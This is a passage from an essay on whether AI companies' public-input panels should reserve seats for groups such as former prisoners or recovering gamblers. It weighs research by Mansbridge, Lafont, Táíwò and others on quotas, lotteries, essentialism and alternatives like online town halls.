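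The quota changed some branches much more than others. Where the share of women among the party's councillors rose by an extra 10 percentage points, the share of competent men rose by an extra 4.4 points after adjusting for each municipality's own trend over time. Without this adjustment, the estimate is 2.5 points. The share of competent women did not change significantly, but that estimate is imprecise and consistent with anything from a fall of about 3 points to a rise of about 5.

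Besley and colleagues attribute the improvement among men to the behaviour of party leaders. A mediocre leader has a reason to fill the list with mediocre candidates, who are less likely to replace him, even if the party then wins fewer votes. The quota seems to have pushed some of these leaders out, and their successors chose better candidates. The overall gain in competence lasted about 12 years and had disappeared by the 2006 election.

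Besley and colleagues review research on other countries, which also gives little support to the fear that members chosen by group identity will be less able. Women who entered the French parliament after a quota law were as active and efficient as the men. An Italian quota raised the education level of politicians of both sexes. The closest of these cases to a descriptive seat is Uganda, which reserves some seats in parliament for women. O'Brien found no difference in quality between the women in those seats and women who had won open ones.

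All this evidence concerns women, who make up half the population, so it fits the case in which Mansbridge expects almost no loss. It is much less informative about reserving a seat for a small group with few applicants. An AI company also should not expect the benefit that Sweden's Social Democrats got. Their quota led to better choices of men largely because it replaced the people who selected candidates, whereas a company that reserves seats on its panel keeps control of appointments.

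### When members depend on the company's briefing

Members of an AI panel often have to judge claims about systems they cannot inspect, whereas a councillor can learn about a bus route by riding it. Lafont (2017), in *Can Democracy be Deliberative & Participatory?*, argues that if good decisions are the only aim, experts who know a complex subject deeply would often do better than lay people with a few days' training.

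Suppose the company tells its panel that a chatbot cannot remember a gambler's instruction from Monday to Saturday unless the company stores sensitive data about every user. The recovering gambler on the panel knows how much such a memory would help, but not whether the claim about data is true. If the company wrote the briefing and chose the witnesses, she may never meet anyone who disputes it. A legislator would at least have staff to ask, and opponents eager to prove the company wrong.

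Choosing members by group identity doesn't cause this difficulty, since jurors chosen by lot have it too. Shared experience may even help members judge part of a briefing. The gambler, for example, would notice if it misdescribed addiction. But her presence could give the panel's conclusion more authority than it deserves, because the conclusion also rests on a technical claim that nobody present could check. Giving members a budget to hire their own engineer would probably help more with this problem than adding another descriptive representative.

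Bagg, in *Sortition as Anti-Corruption*, addresses a related worry among critics, that elites would find it easier to manipulate citizens chosen by lot than elected officials. He traces the danger to open-ended tasks, such as writing laws, which leave much to the discretion of those who set the agenda and lead the discussions. He would therefore give such citizens the narrower task of oversight.

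On an AI panel, the narrower task might be to check whether a sample of a chatbot's replies followed the company's published rules. Members would depend less on the company's account of what is possible, but they would have fewer chances to say that a rule is missing. A company that wants to hear about unformed interests has to set an open task and find another way to limit its influence.

Members could set the agenda themselves. In August 2026 the Connecticut Citizens' Assembly voted 89 to 9 to do so, according to *Troesoyer on the Let’s Make Them Pay podcast (part 2)* (2026), a post on the blog Equality by Lot. The lead facilitator then drew seven members by lot to shape the next session, after which others would replace them. A group that makes up a tenth of the assembly would have no one among the seven in nearly half of such draws (0.9^7 ≈ 0.48). If the group holds descriptive seats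 so that it can raise new questions, it may also need a place among the members who choose which questions the assembly discusses.

### Loyalty and scrutiny

Voters can remove an incompetent representative, but only if they pay attention. A Black member of Congress told Carol Swain that Black voters' loyalty to their incumbents was both an advantage and a disadvantage, and added, "You don't have any vigilance about your performance." Mansbridge takes this as a warning that a shared background can lull voters into thinking someone is looking after their interests.

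Safe seats may explain some of that loyalty. Swain observed that Black members from historically Black districts were practically certain of re-election once they had won their party's primary. Black voters overwhelmingly backed whichever party or candidate gave most support to racial reform. A white Democrat in the same district might therefore have faced little scrutiny too, and one member's remark cannot show how much of the loyalty was due to race.

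Mansbridge expects blind loyalty to fade as more descriptive representatives compete for office and voters can compare them. She saw signs of this in the 1990s. The Congressional Black Caucus and the NAACP, a civil rights organisation, opposed Clarence Thomas's nomination to the Supreme Court although he is Black, and many women's groups no longer supported every woman who ran.

A panel with one seat for each group cannot compare accounts from two members of the same group. If its only former prisoner says inmates never complain about software, her colleagues may feel they have no standing to question her, even if she is generalising from a single prison. A second member who had served time elsewhere could contradict her.

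By the time of *Should Workers Represent Workers?* (2015), Mansbridge considered it clear that, in work beyond formal votes, Black, female and working-class legislators served constituents like themselves better than other legislators did. But she warned that efforts to increase their numbers draw citizens' attention to legislators' backgrounds and away from what they can do and want to do. She still thought these efforts justified in particular historical contexts.

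An AI company could take advantage of this shift in attention. It might truthfully announce that a nurse and a former prisoner have joined its panel. Journalists might then report their life stories without asking whether the panel can delay a product or see the results of safety tests, so readers would not know whether the two members could change anything.

### Deferring to people one did not choose

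Even vigilant citizens cannot vote out a juror or an appointed adviser. Landa and Pevnick (2020), in *Is Random Selection a Cure for the Ills of Electoral Representation?*, point out that regular elections let voters replace poor representatives and give the others a reason to serve voters well. People can criticise or protest against a body chosen by lot, but they have no formal means of holding it to account.

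Landa and Pevnick admit that elections are crude, because a voter must judge years of decisions on many subjects with a single vote. A lottery also removes the temptation to pander to badly informed voters. They still prefer elections for making policy, because voters can limit the damage when representatives go wrong. They think bodies chosen by lot should give elected governments better information and leave the decisions to them.

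Lafont objects to giving citizens' juries the power to decide. In her view, people govern themselves only if they can come to endorse the laws they live under, which requires others to justify those laws to them. When a jury decides, everyone outside it has to accept the judgment of people they did not choose. Supporters often answer that citizens can trust jurors because jurors are like them.

Lafont accepts this in one sense, since jurors are ordinary people and less likely than politicians to have hidden agendas. But jurors do not all share an outsider's values. Suppose 100 jurors hear the same evidence, and 65 support a rule while 35 oppose it. An outsider who trusts people like herself still has to know which jurors share her values. The discussion will also have changed some jurors' minds, so their conclusions may no longer match those of a public that has not heard the evidence.

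In *Against Anti-Democratic Shortcuts*, Lafont (2020) calls accepting such a verdict "politically blind deference", which means deferring to someone without any reason to expect that she will decide as one would have decided given the relevant information. A voter who picks a candidate by tossing a coin has no such reason, but a voter who knows nothing about tax law does have one if she picks a party that shares her values.

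Lafont goes too far when she writes that citizens have no more reason to identify with a jury's majority than with its minority. If the jury was a fair sample of the public, a randomly chosen person would have had about a 65 per cent chance of joining the majority after the same discussion. But a devout user in a mostly secular country knows that her own chance is lower on questions about religion. Lafont's objection is therefore strongest for people with unusual values or experiences, who are often the people organisers reserve seats for.

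A descriptive seat gives them a partial answer. Lafont grants that people can sensibly trust an organisation that shares their aims, as someone concerned about poverty might trust Oxfam. She also discusses a survey by Pow, van Dijk and Marien, in which people wanted a citizens' assembly to include members who shared the trait most relevant to its subject. Prisoners may thus have some reason to trust a former prisoner's judgment on prison software. That reason is weak if background predicts opinions as poorly as rating studies suggest, and the former prisoner's colleagues can always outvote her.

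Supporters of juries also propose that a jury publish its evidence and arguments so that outsiders can check whether they agree. Lafont answers that someone who checks is relying on her own judgment, not the jury's, and that many who check will find that the majority opposes what they value. This is a good objection to simply trusting a jury, but not to publishing its reasons. A user who reads the panel's reasons and rejects them is better placed to object than one who sees only the finished rules.

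Lafont objects to juries that make binding decisions, but she supports several advisory uses. For instance, a minority could cite a jury's conclusions as evidence that most people would agree with the minority if they knew more. Much of her objection doesn't apply to AI panels, since they usually only advise. It still applies to the company that makes the decision, because users did not choose its executives either and have less reason to think the executives are like them. The company would also mislead the public if it presented a panel's advice as the people's choice. Lafont calls it usurpation to present the views of jurors who have deliberated as the voice of the people.

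### Explanation in place of sanctions

Mansbridge (2005), in *The Fallacy of Tightening the Reins*, doubts that the threat of punishment is always the best way to keep representatives honest. She cites an experiment in which the psychologist Edward Deci had people solve puzzles over three sessions and paid some of them in the second session only. In the third, when the experimenter left the room, the people who had been paid solved fewer puzzles than those who had not. Mansbridge infers that outside rewards and penalties can weaken people's own wish to do a job well, though solving puzzles in a laboratory is very different from serving in parliament.

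Mansbridge's alternative is introspective representation, in which constituents rely mostly on choosing the right representative rather than on monitoring her. It works only if the representative already wants what her constituents want and they have good information about her motives. Mansbridge (2008) argues in *A 'Selection Model' of Political Representation* that this approach is efficient when representatives face unpredictable decisions, are hard to monitor and need to act flexibly. Members of an AI panel who deal with new questions are in much the same position.

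Explanation then removes much of the need for sanctions. Mansbridge distinguishes narrative accountability, in which representatives give their reasons, from deliberative accountability, in which the people they represent can also question them and reply. In her 2023 essay, she gives the example of Senator Elizabeth Warren. Because she and Warren want broadly the same things, she thinks an explanation from Warren is usually more fitting and efficient than monitoring and the threat of punishment.

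A group can explain its decisions without meeting in public. Mansbridge points to the US Supreme Court, whose judges deliberate in secret but publish their reasons and the facts they rely on. A panel on AI values could do the same. A former prisoner could then describe a humiliating search to her colleagues without it appearing in a newspaper, and the public could still read why the panel wanted a rule on searches.

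However, Mansbridge still wants voters to be able to keep a good representative or replace a bad one fairly easily, with some monitoring as a backup. Warren's constituents elected her and can vote her out, but prisoners can neither choose nor remove the former prisoner on the company's panel, and they may know nothing about her motives. If her aims differ from theirs, a well-written explanation may only make the difference harder to see.

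### When the company picks the members

Mansbridge's approach could work very well for the company, which interviews candidates and can appoint those who already want what it wants. It then doesn't need to pressure them, and they can truthfully say that nobody told them what to conclude. Careful selection makes representatives loyal to whoever selects them, so it serves prisoners only if they or people they trust help make the selection.

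Suppose 40 former prisoners apply for three places, and 12 of them support the company's draft rules. If the company appoints the members, it can fill all three places with supporters. If it draws names at random from the 40, the chance of getting three supporters is only about 2 per cent. Lafont has doubts about juries, but she counts random selection as a protection against politicians and interest groups who want to co-opt members. A company gives up that protection when it fills descriptive seats by appointment, but it can keep it by reserving seats for a group and drawing lots within the group.

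A lottery has the drawback of giving up some competence. Among the ten former prisoners in the earlier example, the most able was about 1.5 standard deviations above average, while one drawn at random would be expected to be average. If a separate body first shortlisted the five most able and the company drew one of them by lot, that person would be expected to be about 0.7 standard deviations above average. The body would need to be somewhat independent of the company and of any organisation that wanted a seat for its allies.

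A member who enjoys the work or needs the fee may want a second term, and the company's power to reappoint her can then influence her much as an election would, with the company as the only voter. A single fixed term, with the fee guaranteed in advance, would remove that pressure. Prisoners would still be unable to have her dismissed for neglecting them, unless the rules gave someone other than the company the power to dismiss her.

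## Which groups should get seats, and do reserved seats harden group identities?

A lottery can choose which former prisoners join an AI panel, but someone must first decide that former prisoners, and not other groups, should have reserved seats. Morone and Marmor, who raised the examples of left-handers and redheads, thought no principle could guide this choice. Mansbridge answered that a group should be included in the discussion when its perspective is relevant to the decision.

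Mansbridge's rule does not entitle every distinctive outlook to a seat. She would have the selection process work to some degree against useless or harmful views. For example, people who enjoy tricking chatbots into insulting strangers know a lot about the weaknesses of a chatbot's rules, but a panel could learn this by calling one of them as a witness, without giving them a seat.

She also accepts that people will often dispute which perspectives are relevant. On an AI panel, the company would usually decide this before discussion began. If it thinks of its chatbot as an office tool, it may see no reason to include a recovering gambler. If it published the proposed list of groups and let outsiders argue for additions, it might find out what it had overlooked.

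### Three screening questions

Mansbridge offers three questions for identifying the groups with the best claim to extra seats in a legislature:

- What in the electoral process has left the group with a smaller share of seats than its share of the population? Chance alone would not produce a large and lasting shortfall.
- Do the group's members consider themselves able to represent themselves adequately?
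- Is there evidence that dominant groups ever deliberately made it difficult or illegal for them to do so?

Left-handers have no claim to seats unless someone shows that they are underrepresented. Toddlers hold no seats, but they have no claim either, because they do not consider themselves able to legislate. Women and Black Americans pass all three tests, since the law once denied many of them the vote. A group can also pass without having faced a legal ban. Mansbridge notes that discrimination against gay men and lesbians ran so deep that it kept them out of politics without a law.

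Former prisoners would probably qualify for reserved seats, because almost every US state stops people from voting while they are in prison for a serious crime. Recovering gamblers would not, because nobody has barred them from public life for gambling. But a recovering gambler may be more useful than a former prisoner on a panel discussing whether a chatbot should help someone place a bet.

The screening questions and the test of relevance can give different answers, because a history of exclusion gives a group a claim to a remedy, while relevance depends on what its members could add to a particular discussion. A company that reserves seats to get better rules should therefore rely mainly on relevance. History is still a useful clue, since Mansbridge thinks distrust between groups usually comes from past discrimination. But it will miss groups that the technology creates, such as people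 who depend on a companion chatbot.

### How many seats?

If organisers draw a panel of 40 purely at random, as in the table, a group that makes up 2 per cent of the population will seldom get more than two members. Its chances of doing so are better on larger panels.

| Panel size | No member of the group (%) | Three or more members (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 40 | 45 | 5 |
| 100 | 13 | 32 |
| 200 | 2 | 76 |
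| 265 | 0.5 | 90 |

In theory, one member may be enough to represent a group, but Mansbridge gave practical reasons for wanting more. Several members can develop ideas together, and with a critical mass, nobody has to speak up alone. They can also sit on more committees and express disagreements within the group.

A single representative can report that others in her group disagree with her, but she may not make their case well. Adding seats makes it more likely that both opinions are represented. If 70 per cent of former prisoners favour a rule and 30 per cent oppose it, the chance that members drawn at random from the group will include both opinions is 42 per cent with two members, 63 per cent with three and 83 per cent with five.

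Seating a group's members together to give them critical mass leaves fewer committees with a member of that group. Suppose a panel of 40 includes three former prisoners and splits into five tables of eight. Sitting together would let the three support one another but leave four tables without a former prisoner, while spreading out would leave each of them alone. Organisers could let them meet first as a group and then move between tables.

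Some people given seats will also drop out. In *Alternates, Assemble! Selecting Optimal Alternates for Citizens' Assemblies*, Assos, Baharav and colleagues (2025) studied 25 assemblies in the United States and Canada. Young people, Indigenous people, racial minorities, people without secure housing and those with the least education dropped out disproportionately often. Assos and colleagues suggest that people with fewer resources find it harder to cope when childcare falls through or an employer changes a shift.

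If each former prisoner has a 20 per cent chance of dropping out, a single reserved seat will be empty in one panel out of five. If members drop out independently, three reserved seats will all be empty less than 1 per cent of the time. Organisers often keep substitutes ready, and Assos and colleagues developed a method that uses past dropout rates to choose them. In tests on data from real assemblies, it preserved a panel's balance better than the usual methods and needed fewer substitutes.

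Three seats out of 40 is nearly four times the proportional share of a group of 2 per cent. The extra seats do little harm in discussion, and Mansbridge accepts extra representation for a useful perspective that a proportional body would lack. In a close vote, though, the group would have too much influence. The panel could count each of the three votes as about a quarter of a vote, or send the company its reasons instead of a tally.

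A panel can reserve seats for only a limited number of groups. If ten groups each had three seats on a 40-member panel, and no member belonged to more than one of them, only ten seats would remain for everyone else.

### What essentialism assumes

Reserved seats may also encourage essentialism, the belief that all members of a group share a nature. Mansbridge considers this the greatest drawback of selective descriptive representation. In its most extreme form, it is the belief that this nature gives members common interests that outweigh anything that divides them.

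Everyone, to some extent, thinks of a whole category in terms of one standard example. Mansbridge observes that people who hear the word "table" tend to picture something brown with four legs, and forget other kinds. The standard picture of a social group usually comes from its most powerful members. Feminist organisations that appealed to "sisterhood" mostly described the concerns of white middle-class women. Some Black feminists who objected to this then wrote as though all Black women shared one standpoint. Physical markers such as skin colour make the problem worse, because they lead people to see what a group has in common as biological when it is a product of history.

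A panel deciding on AI values could make the same mistake by asking its only former prisoner what "prisoners" want. If he spent ten years in a men's prison, his answer may leave out women awaiting trial, and his colleagues may not notice the omission.

Essentialism also limits whom a representative can speak for. One advocate of descriptive representation wrote in 1983 that "it is impossible for men to represent women". Mansbridge points out that this implies women cannot represent men. If representing people requires sharing their nature, a woman in parliament can speak for only about half of her constituents, and male voters have a reason to reject her. The statement also implies that any woman represents all women equally well, whatever her race or politics. The weaker claim that women are more likely to notice certain problems has neither implication.

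Another worry is that people who learn to see themselves as members of a subgroup will care less about the whole. Mansbridge thinks this depends on the institution, and compares two academic associations that gave more power to their specialist sections. The American Psychological Association seemed to break up into separate bodies, while the American Political Science Association seemed to become livelier. She knew of no comparative research that explained when each result was likely.

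### Giving reasons that do not depend on a shared nature

Mansbridge would reduce essentialism by justifying reserved seats with contingent reasons, based on a group's history and present circumstances. A company could say that it reserves places for former prisoners because few of them apply, many distrust the company, and its rules affect them. It would not need to claim that only a prisoner can understand prison. Such reasons also imply that the seats should end once circumstances change. She also recommends encouraging dissent within groups and writing about "perspectives" in the plural.

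In a 2005 essay on gender quotas, Mansbridge argued that women could not win a significant share of seats in any existing country without some form of quota. She accepted that quotas would "inevitably increase essentialist beliefs", but thought a campaign to explain the reasons for them could reduce the worst effects. She also wanted quotas to be as flexible as possible because the need for them should decline. A party can change a quota in its own rules at a conference, but a quota written into a constitution may outlast the conditions that justified it.

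In a 1994 essay, Iris Marion Young offered a way to think about groups without assuming that their members share a nature. She borrowed Jean-Paul Sartre's idea of a series, such as a line of people waiting for a bus. The same timetable affects them all, though they may have nothing else in common. If the bus fails to come and they organise a complaint, they become a group in a stronger sense. Young described women as a series because they face many of the same social arrangements, such as the expectation that they will do most of the housework, but respond to them in different ways.

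In 1997 Young added that people in similar social positions share a perspective, meaning the experiences and questions from which they start to reason, though they need not reach the same conclusions. Two former prisoners could disagree about whether a prison should use AI to assess inmates, and both could still bring a prisoner's perspective to the panel. This fits the evidence that group membership only weakly predicts what individuals want from AI.

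### Do reserved seats strengthen stereotypes?

The closest experiments measure stereotypes about what a group can do, which is only part of essentialism. Clayton (2018), in *Do Gender Quotas Really Reduce Bias?*, studied Lesotho, where only women could stand in 30 per cent of local electoral divisions from 2005 to 2011. The electoral commission chose these divisions at random, so later differences in attitudes between these and other divisions were probably due to the quota.

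In a 2012 survey of 996 people, living in a formerly reserved division made no clear difference to whether respondents thought men were better leaders, women should have equal rights, or boys should go to school before girls. In 2014, Clayton also gave 101 people a computer test of how quickly they associated men with leadership and women with the home, and the average results again did not differ. Young women in the reserved divisions seemed somewhat more egalitarian on both measures, but this finding depended on how she analysed the data.

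India has a similar policy, which earlier research found weakened men's association of women with domestic life. That effect was more than seven times as large as any average effect on men or women in the computer test in Lesotho. There is no evidence from either country that reserved seats strengthened stereotypes about women's roles on average.

Someone can believe that women make excellent leaders and also that they all want the same things. A voter who saw a woman run her village council well might gain respect for women's ability while becoming more convinced that women share the same interests. So Mansbridge's prediction about essentialist beliefs still seems untested.

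A reserved seat could also damage the reputation of the person who holds it. *Subjective effects of gender quotas* reports an experiment with more than 1,000 party elites in Austria, Germany and Switzerland. Describing a politician as a "quota woman" had a negative effect only among radical-right elites. Centre-right elites tended to oppose quotas but did not hold this against the women who benefited. Party elites work with women politicians, so the public might react differently to a stranger described this way.

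Researchers could test Mansbridge's remedy by describing the same panel, with seats reserved for former prisoners, to two random sets of people. They would tell one set that the seats are reserved because few former prisoners apply, and the other that they are reserved because only prisoners can understand prison. If contingent reasons reduce essentialism, the first set should be less likely to say that all prisoners want the same thing.

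### Which member of the group?

Once a group has a seat, some of its members may be much better placed than others to fill it. The political theorist Suzanne Dovi, in *Preferable descriptive representatives* (2002), argues that some descriptive representatives are better than others and that theorists should say which. She recommends choosing people who have strong mutual relationships with the dispossessed subgroups of a historically disadvantaged group, meaning those who are worst off within it.

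Two former prisoners might apply for a place. One served six months for fraud, returned to a well-paid job and never mentions prison. The other served a shorter sentence but runs a weekly meeting for people who leave prison with nowhere to live. The first has more experience of prison, but Dovi's criterion favours the second because of her relationship with homeless former prisoners. That relationship must be mutual, so an applicant who says she cares about them doesn't meet the criterion unless they also know her and have some reason to confide in her.

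The philosopher Olúfẹ́mi Táíwò, in *Being-in-the-Room Privilege*, explains why the wrong person often gets the seat. A journalist offered to hand him a story she was planning because she had "no idea what it's like to be Black". He is Black, but he was also a professor and had not grown up in the kind of poor neighbourhood she had in mind. He thinks that if he had, she would probably never have been talking to him.

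This kind of selection begins long before anyone chooses a panel. Táíwò attributes his career partly to a 1965 US immigration law that favoured skilled workers, including his parents. About 112,000 Nigerian Americans have advanced degrees, while 82 million Nigerians live on less than a dollar a day. He uses the term "elite capture" for cases where the most advantaged members of a group gain control of its political agenda and resources.

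A lottery among applicants does not prevent this. If one former prisoner in ten has a degree, and graduates are five times as likely as others to apply, graduates will make up 36 per cent of applicants and, on average, the same share of those drawn. A company could send invitations through hostels and probation offices, or draw lots only among applicants endorsed by people recently released from prison. An endorsement would also be a rough test of whether an applicant has the relationships that Dovi wants.

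Táíwò accepts that listening to whichever member of a group is present is often better than ignoring the group. But he objects to deference as a general rule because it lets other people avoid responsibility for their own judgment and directs attention to relations among those present instead of to the people who were left out. He prefers to build new institutions that are accountable to them.

His example is Flint, Michigan, which switched its water supply to the Flint River in 2014. Residents soon reported discoloured, foul-smelling tap water, but the state's environmental agency insisted that it was safe. The official who oversaw the switch was Black, like many of the people it harmed. Residents needed proof that the water contained lead, not someone who understood how it felt to drink it, so they handed out sampling kits and worked with scientists who could prove it in their laboratories.

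For prisoners, an equivalent might be a project that collected risk scores from many inmates and paid a statistician to check them for errors. A former prisoner on an AI panel could use the findings, and the project could publish them if the company ignored her. But laboratories could measure the harm in Flint, and it is less clear what anyone would measure to decide how a chatbot should speak to someone who has just left prison.

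Some people would accept a good representative from outside their group. For *Imagined constituents*, De Jong (2025) held 19 focus groups with 98 members of minorities in Germany and the Netherlands. Participants valued politicians who could imagine what their lives were like, whether or not those politicians shared their background. Focus groups are too small to show how common this view is, but they help explain why people may reject a representative who shares their ethnicity and seems to know nothing about their circumstances.

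### What makes people feel represented?

Kalayci, Varsamis and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Human Perception of Representation in Citizens' Assemblies*, tested which traits matter to people in Britain. They showed 1,151 respondents pairs of invented assembly members and asked which would represent them better. Each profile gave the person's gender, age, ethnicity, disability status, education, region and type of area. Profiles for an assembly on general issues also gave the party the person supported, and profiles for an assembly on climate change gave how concerned the person was about the climate. The researchers varied the traits at random so they could estimate how much a mismatch with the respondent on each trait reduced a profile's chance of being chosen.

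Party mattered most for the general assembly, and climate concern for the climate assembly. When another 576 respondents saw both traits in profiles for a climate assembly, party had the larger effect, but climate concern mattered more than any demographic trait. Background also mattered. In the general assembly, respondents aged 16 to 29 were about 21 percentage points less likely to choose a profile from a different age group. Women were about 12 points less likely to choose a profile of a different gender, and men about 5 points less likely.

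These results support what Phillips calls the politics of ideas, as opposed to the politics of presence, at least as an account of what people want. But respondents had only a short list of traits to go on, and party is a convenient summary of many opinions. They could infer less from party about members of a panel on companion chatbots, an issue on which the parties have taken few positions. The profiles also left out specific experiences, such as living through a flood, that might have made someone a better representative on climate change. And people may feel well represented by a member who shares their opinions but notices nothing they would have missed.

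Kalayci and colleagues also tested whether organisers can balance a panel's opinions by balancing its demographics. For each of four sets of rules, they simulated 250 panels of 40 people drawn from their respondents. The table shows how many members, on average, they would have had to replace for the panel's levels of climate concern to match those of all the respondents.

| Traits the panel had to match | Members out of place on climate concern (of 40) |
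| --- | --- |
| None (purely random) | 3.8 |
| Seven demographic traits | 3.8 |
| Seven demographic traits and party | 3.6 |
| Seven demographic traits, party and climate concern | 1.4 |

Party quotas barely helped, even though 69 per cent of Green supporters were very concerned about the climate, compared with 15 per cent of Reform UK supporters. Organisers who want a balance of opinions on AI should therefore ask applicants for those opinions, at least on the questions they have already thought of.

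Several respondents commented on matching people by background. One wrote, "You end up stereotyping to try and get that result, which is grim." Another doubted that ethnicity, gender or disability made someone a better personal representative, but still wanted the assembly to include people from these groups. These two views are compatible, since a woman may prefer a man who shares her politics to speak for her and still object to an assembly with no women. When Kalayci and colleagues asked what other qualities mattered, respondents most often mentioned how members deliberate, such as whether they listen and keep an open mind.

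### People who belong to several groups

A panel can meet every quota and still leave out people who belong to two of the groups. Suppose half the members of a panel of 40 must be women and eight must be disabled. The organisers could satisfy both rules with eight disabled men and no disabled women. Quotas for every combination soon become impossible, since two sexes, four age bands, five ethnic groups and a yes-or-no question about disability produce 80 combinations, twice the number of seats.

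EU-CIEMBLY, an EU-funded research project, is looking for other ways to include people who face several kinds of disadvantage at once. CORDIS's *Unlocking true inclusion in citizens' assemblies* (2026) describes its three pilot assemblies. In Colchester, England, affected communities helped set the agenda from the start. A national pilot is examining how recruitment and the choice of content can reflect the experiences of people from overlapping groups. The third brings together people from across Europe who are badly affected by insecure housing, so they can deliberate among themselves.

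The European housing assembly deals with the shortage of seats by including only people without secure housing, so every member has relevant experience. Members can differ in race, age and disability without each having to represent a group, and they have a critical mass from the start. But nobody with secure housing is there to question them, so another body would still have to weigh their proposals against other interests.

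According to CORDIS, the project wants organisers to work on inclusion continuously, not just during recruitment. It recommends childcare, transport, digital training and regular checks on whether members can take part fully, which might also reduce the dropout rates that Assos and colleagues found. Its facilitators learn to value different ways of speaking and to notice who holds power in a discussion. The project improves its methods from one pilot to the next, which is sensible for organisers but makes it hard to tell which change produced which result.

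People may also disagree with an organiser about which groups they belong to. *Political Representation and Intersectionality* draws on 12 focus groups with 65 Dutch citizens of Turkish, Moroccan and Surinamese background. Participants' own identifications explained their judgments of representatives better than the labels researchers had given them. Young women of colour who lacked role models were particularly likely to value seeing someone like themselves in politics. An organiser could let applicants describe in their own words which experiences they would bring to a panel, then reserve places for people with the experiences its subject requires. For example, a form might record a woman only as "Moroccan Dutch" when her five years of caring for a disabled brother might be the main reason a panel on health chatbots needs her.

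## Can communication be repaired without descriptive seats?

A company could learn what the woman knows from caring for her brother without giving her a seat. It could interview her, invite her to an online meeting, or let her report each problem she has with its chatbot. To replace a descriptive seat, such a method would have to get people to speak candidly, reveal problems that nobody has named, and lead the group to believe the company when it explains its decisions.

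Seats do not reliably do all three. Experiments show that people are more willing to contact a representative who shares their identity, but consultations on AI have provided little evidence that members of a group discover problems no one has yet named. An alternative therefore only has to work about as well as a seat, and it might reach far more people.

### Contact that continues

One alternative is to aim for recursive representation, whoever the representatives are. Mansbridge (2017), in *Recursive Representation in the Representative System*, wants representatives and constituents to keep revising their views in response to each other. Suppose the councillor tells the tenant that her proposed police review board has a legal flaw. She asks whether an independent inspector would avoid it, he consults a lawyer, and a week later he sends her a new plan to criticise.

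In the Democratic Audit interview *Lend us your ears* (2017), however, Mansbridge says that politicians' "two-way communication" usually consists of two separate one-way messages. The tenant's letter and the form letter she got back are an example.

Repeated exchanges let a distrustful person check what a representative does. If the councillor consults the lawyer, the tenant has a reason to tell him a little more next time, perhaps about her sons. But she has to begin while she still distrusts him, and Mansbridge thinks descriptive representatives make this kind of contact easier.

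Recursive communication is also rare. According to LSE's *Recursive communication on mitigating today's crisis of legitimacy* (2017), Mansbridge told an audience that it did not exist in government and that nobody there saw it as a goal. Her paper makes an exception for the most active and affluent donors, and for some constituents at the local level. A bank that spends millions on AI services can probably get similar attention from an AI company, but a prisoner cannot. In *Recursive Representation and Democratic Innovation*, Smith finds plenty of evidence that good practices can empower citizens, but says that getting representatives to play their part is a weak point.

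### Online town halls

In 2006, twelve members of the US House of Representatives held online meetings with constituents that came closer to the ideal. Neblo, Esterling and Lazer's *Politics with the People* (2018) presents these meetings as a step towards "directly representative democracy". A survey firm recruited a cross-section of constituents in each district, and the researchers sent them neutral reading on immigration. Some of them, chosen at random, were also invited to meet their own representative online.

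About 20 constituents attended each of the 19 meetings. They typed questions, and a moderator passed on all but the repetitive or off-topic ones. The representative answered aloud for 35 minutes, and the constituents then had 25 minutes to talk among themselves. In 2008 the researchers held a larger meeting, at which 175 people questioned Senator Carl Levin about policy on terrorism and detainees.

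In *Field experiment evidence of substantive, attributional, and behavioral persuasion*, Minozzi, Neblo and colleagues (2015) estimated that attending a House meeting raised constituents' trust in their representative by 12 points on a 100-point scale, and their intention to vote for them by 14 points. Constituents also moved towards the representative's position on a path to citizenship for undocumented immigrants. They did not move significantly on the number of legal immigrants, which they hardly discussed at the meetings, so the discussion seems to have changed their minds.

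*Does Familiarity Breed Esteem?* (Esterling, Minozzi and Neblo, 2023) later found that getting to know a representative improved constituents' opinions, though the gain was statistically clear only among supporters of the same party. Contact can therefore raise trust without matching representatives to constituents by background, at least among people willing to come. UC Riverside's *Town Halls* (2018) reports that about 35 per cent of the people organisers contacted agreed to attend, and the most distrustful may have been among those who did not. However, *Who Wants To Deliberate—And Why?* (Neblo, Esterling and colleagues, 2010) found that the people less likely to take part in party politics were the most interested in deliberating.

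The format may help people speak. Typing hides a person's appearance and prevents interruptions, and Esterling and colleagues report equal participation by sex, race, age and education in the 2006 meetings. But in *Demographics and (Equal?) Voice* (2021), Kennedy, Sokhey and colleagues found that non-white participants and the oldest participants contributed less to 275 online discussions among more than 1,600 people, though most differences were small. Neither result shows how frank people were, because a former prisoner could type five questions about immigration without mentioning prison.

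Town halls are less suited to finding unnamed problems, because the organisers choose the topic and the reading beforehand. As with small juries, chance would also leave small groups out of many meetings. An AI company could avoid leaving out former prisoners, for example, by holding a meeting just for them.

The experiments also measured changes only in constituents, not in their representatives. Lee (2019), in *The New Town Hall*, writes that the effect on members of Congress was "still to be seen". She adds that congressional offices lacked the staff to repeat the meetings, a problem that a large AI company could easily solve. But a company that copied the format might gain trust and support for its rules without changing any of those rules.

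### Go-betweens and separate meetings

People who would not speak frankly to a company may do so to someone they already know. A prisoners' charity could act as a go-between, or train former prisoners as community researchers and pay them to interview others. One researcher could interview 40 people from several prisons, whereas a panel member may know only her own prison. The interviews would still draw on shared experience, but the former prisoner would contribute as an interviewer in the community rather than as a member of the company's panel.

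In *Democracy's Deficit*, García-Castañon asks what would happen if racial minorities heard more often from organisations or people who look like them. The study distinguishes contact by community organisations from contact by political parties, which have mainly tried to mobilise white voters. The distinction also matters for an AI company, because a charity that has found someone a place to live has earned trust that the company lacks. The charity may lose that trust if interviewees never learn what the company did with their answers.

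A go-between's report is also fixed once she has written it. If a panel member proposes a different rule halfway through a meeting, the 40 interviewees are not there to object. The report may leave out the detail that would have settled the point, as the short rules in STELA did.

A group could also work out its ideas by itself first, as the Black Maternal Health Caucus did. Mansbridge calls this "enclave" deliberation. Even an enclave can overlook some of its members. Black women in Congress, for example, could join the Congressional Black Caucus and the women's caucus, but they still needed caucuses of their own.

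After a caucus meets, its members return to the chamber, where they can speak and vote. A group without seats can only send the panel its conclusions. Suppose former prisoners ask that a chatbot never mention a user's criminal record, and the company replies that users sometimes need help explaining that record to an employer. Somebody in the room would have to suggest a narrower rule. The group could send two delegates for that part of the meeting, and the panel could return its revised draft to the group before voting. For that afternoon, the delegates would do much the same work as members who hold descriptive seats for a year.

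### Reports from people the system affects

With each of these methods, an organiser decides whom to ask. *Aggregated Individual Reporting for Post-Deployment Evaluation* (Dai, Raji and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes letting anyone affected by an AI system report a bad experience. An administrator would look for patterns in the reports and act on them. The administrator could be the developer, a customer such as a hospital, or an outside body such as a charity.

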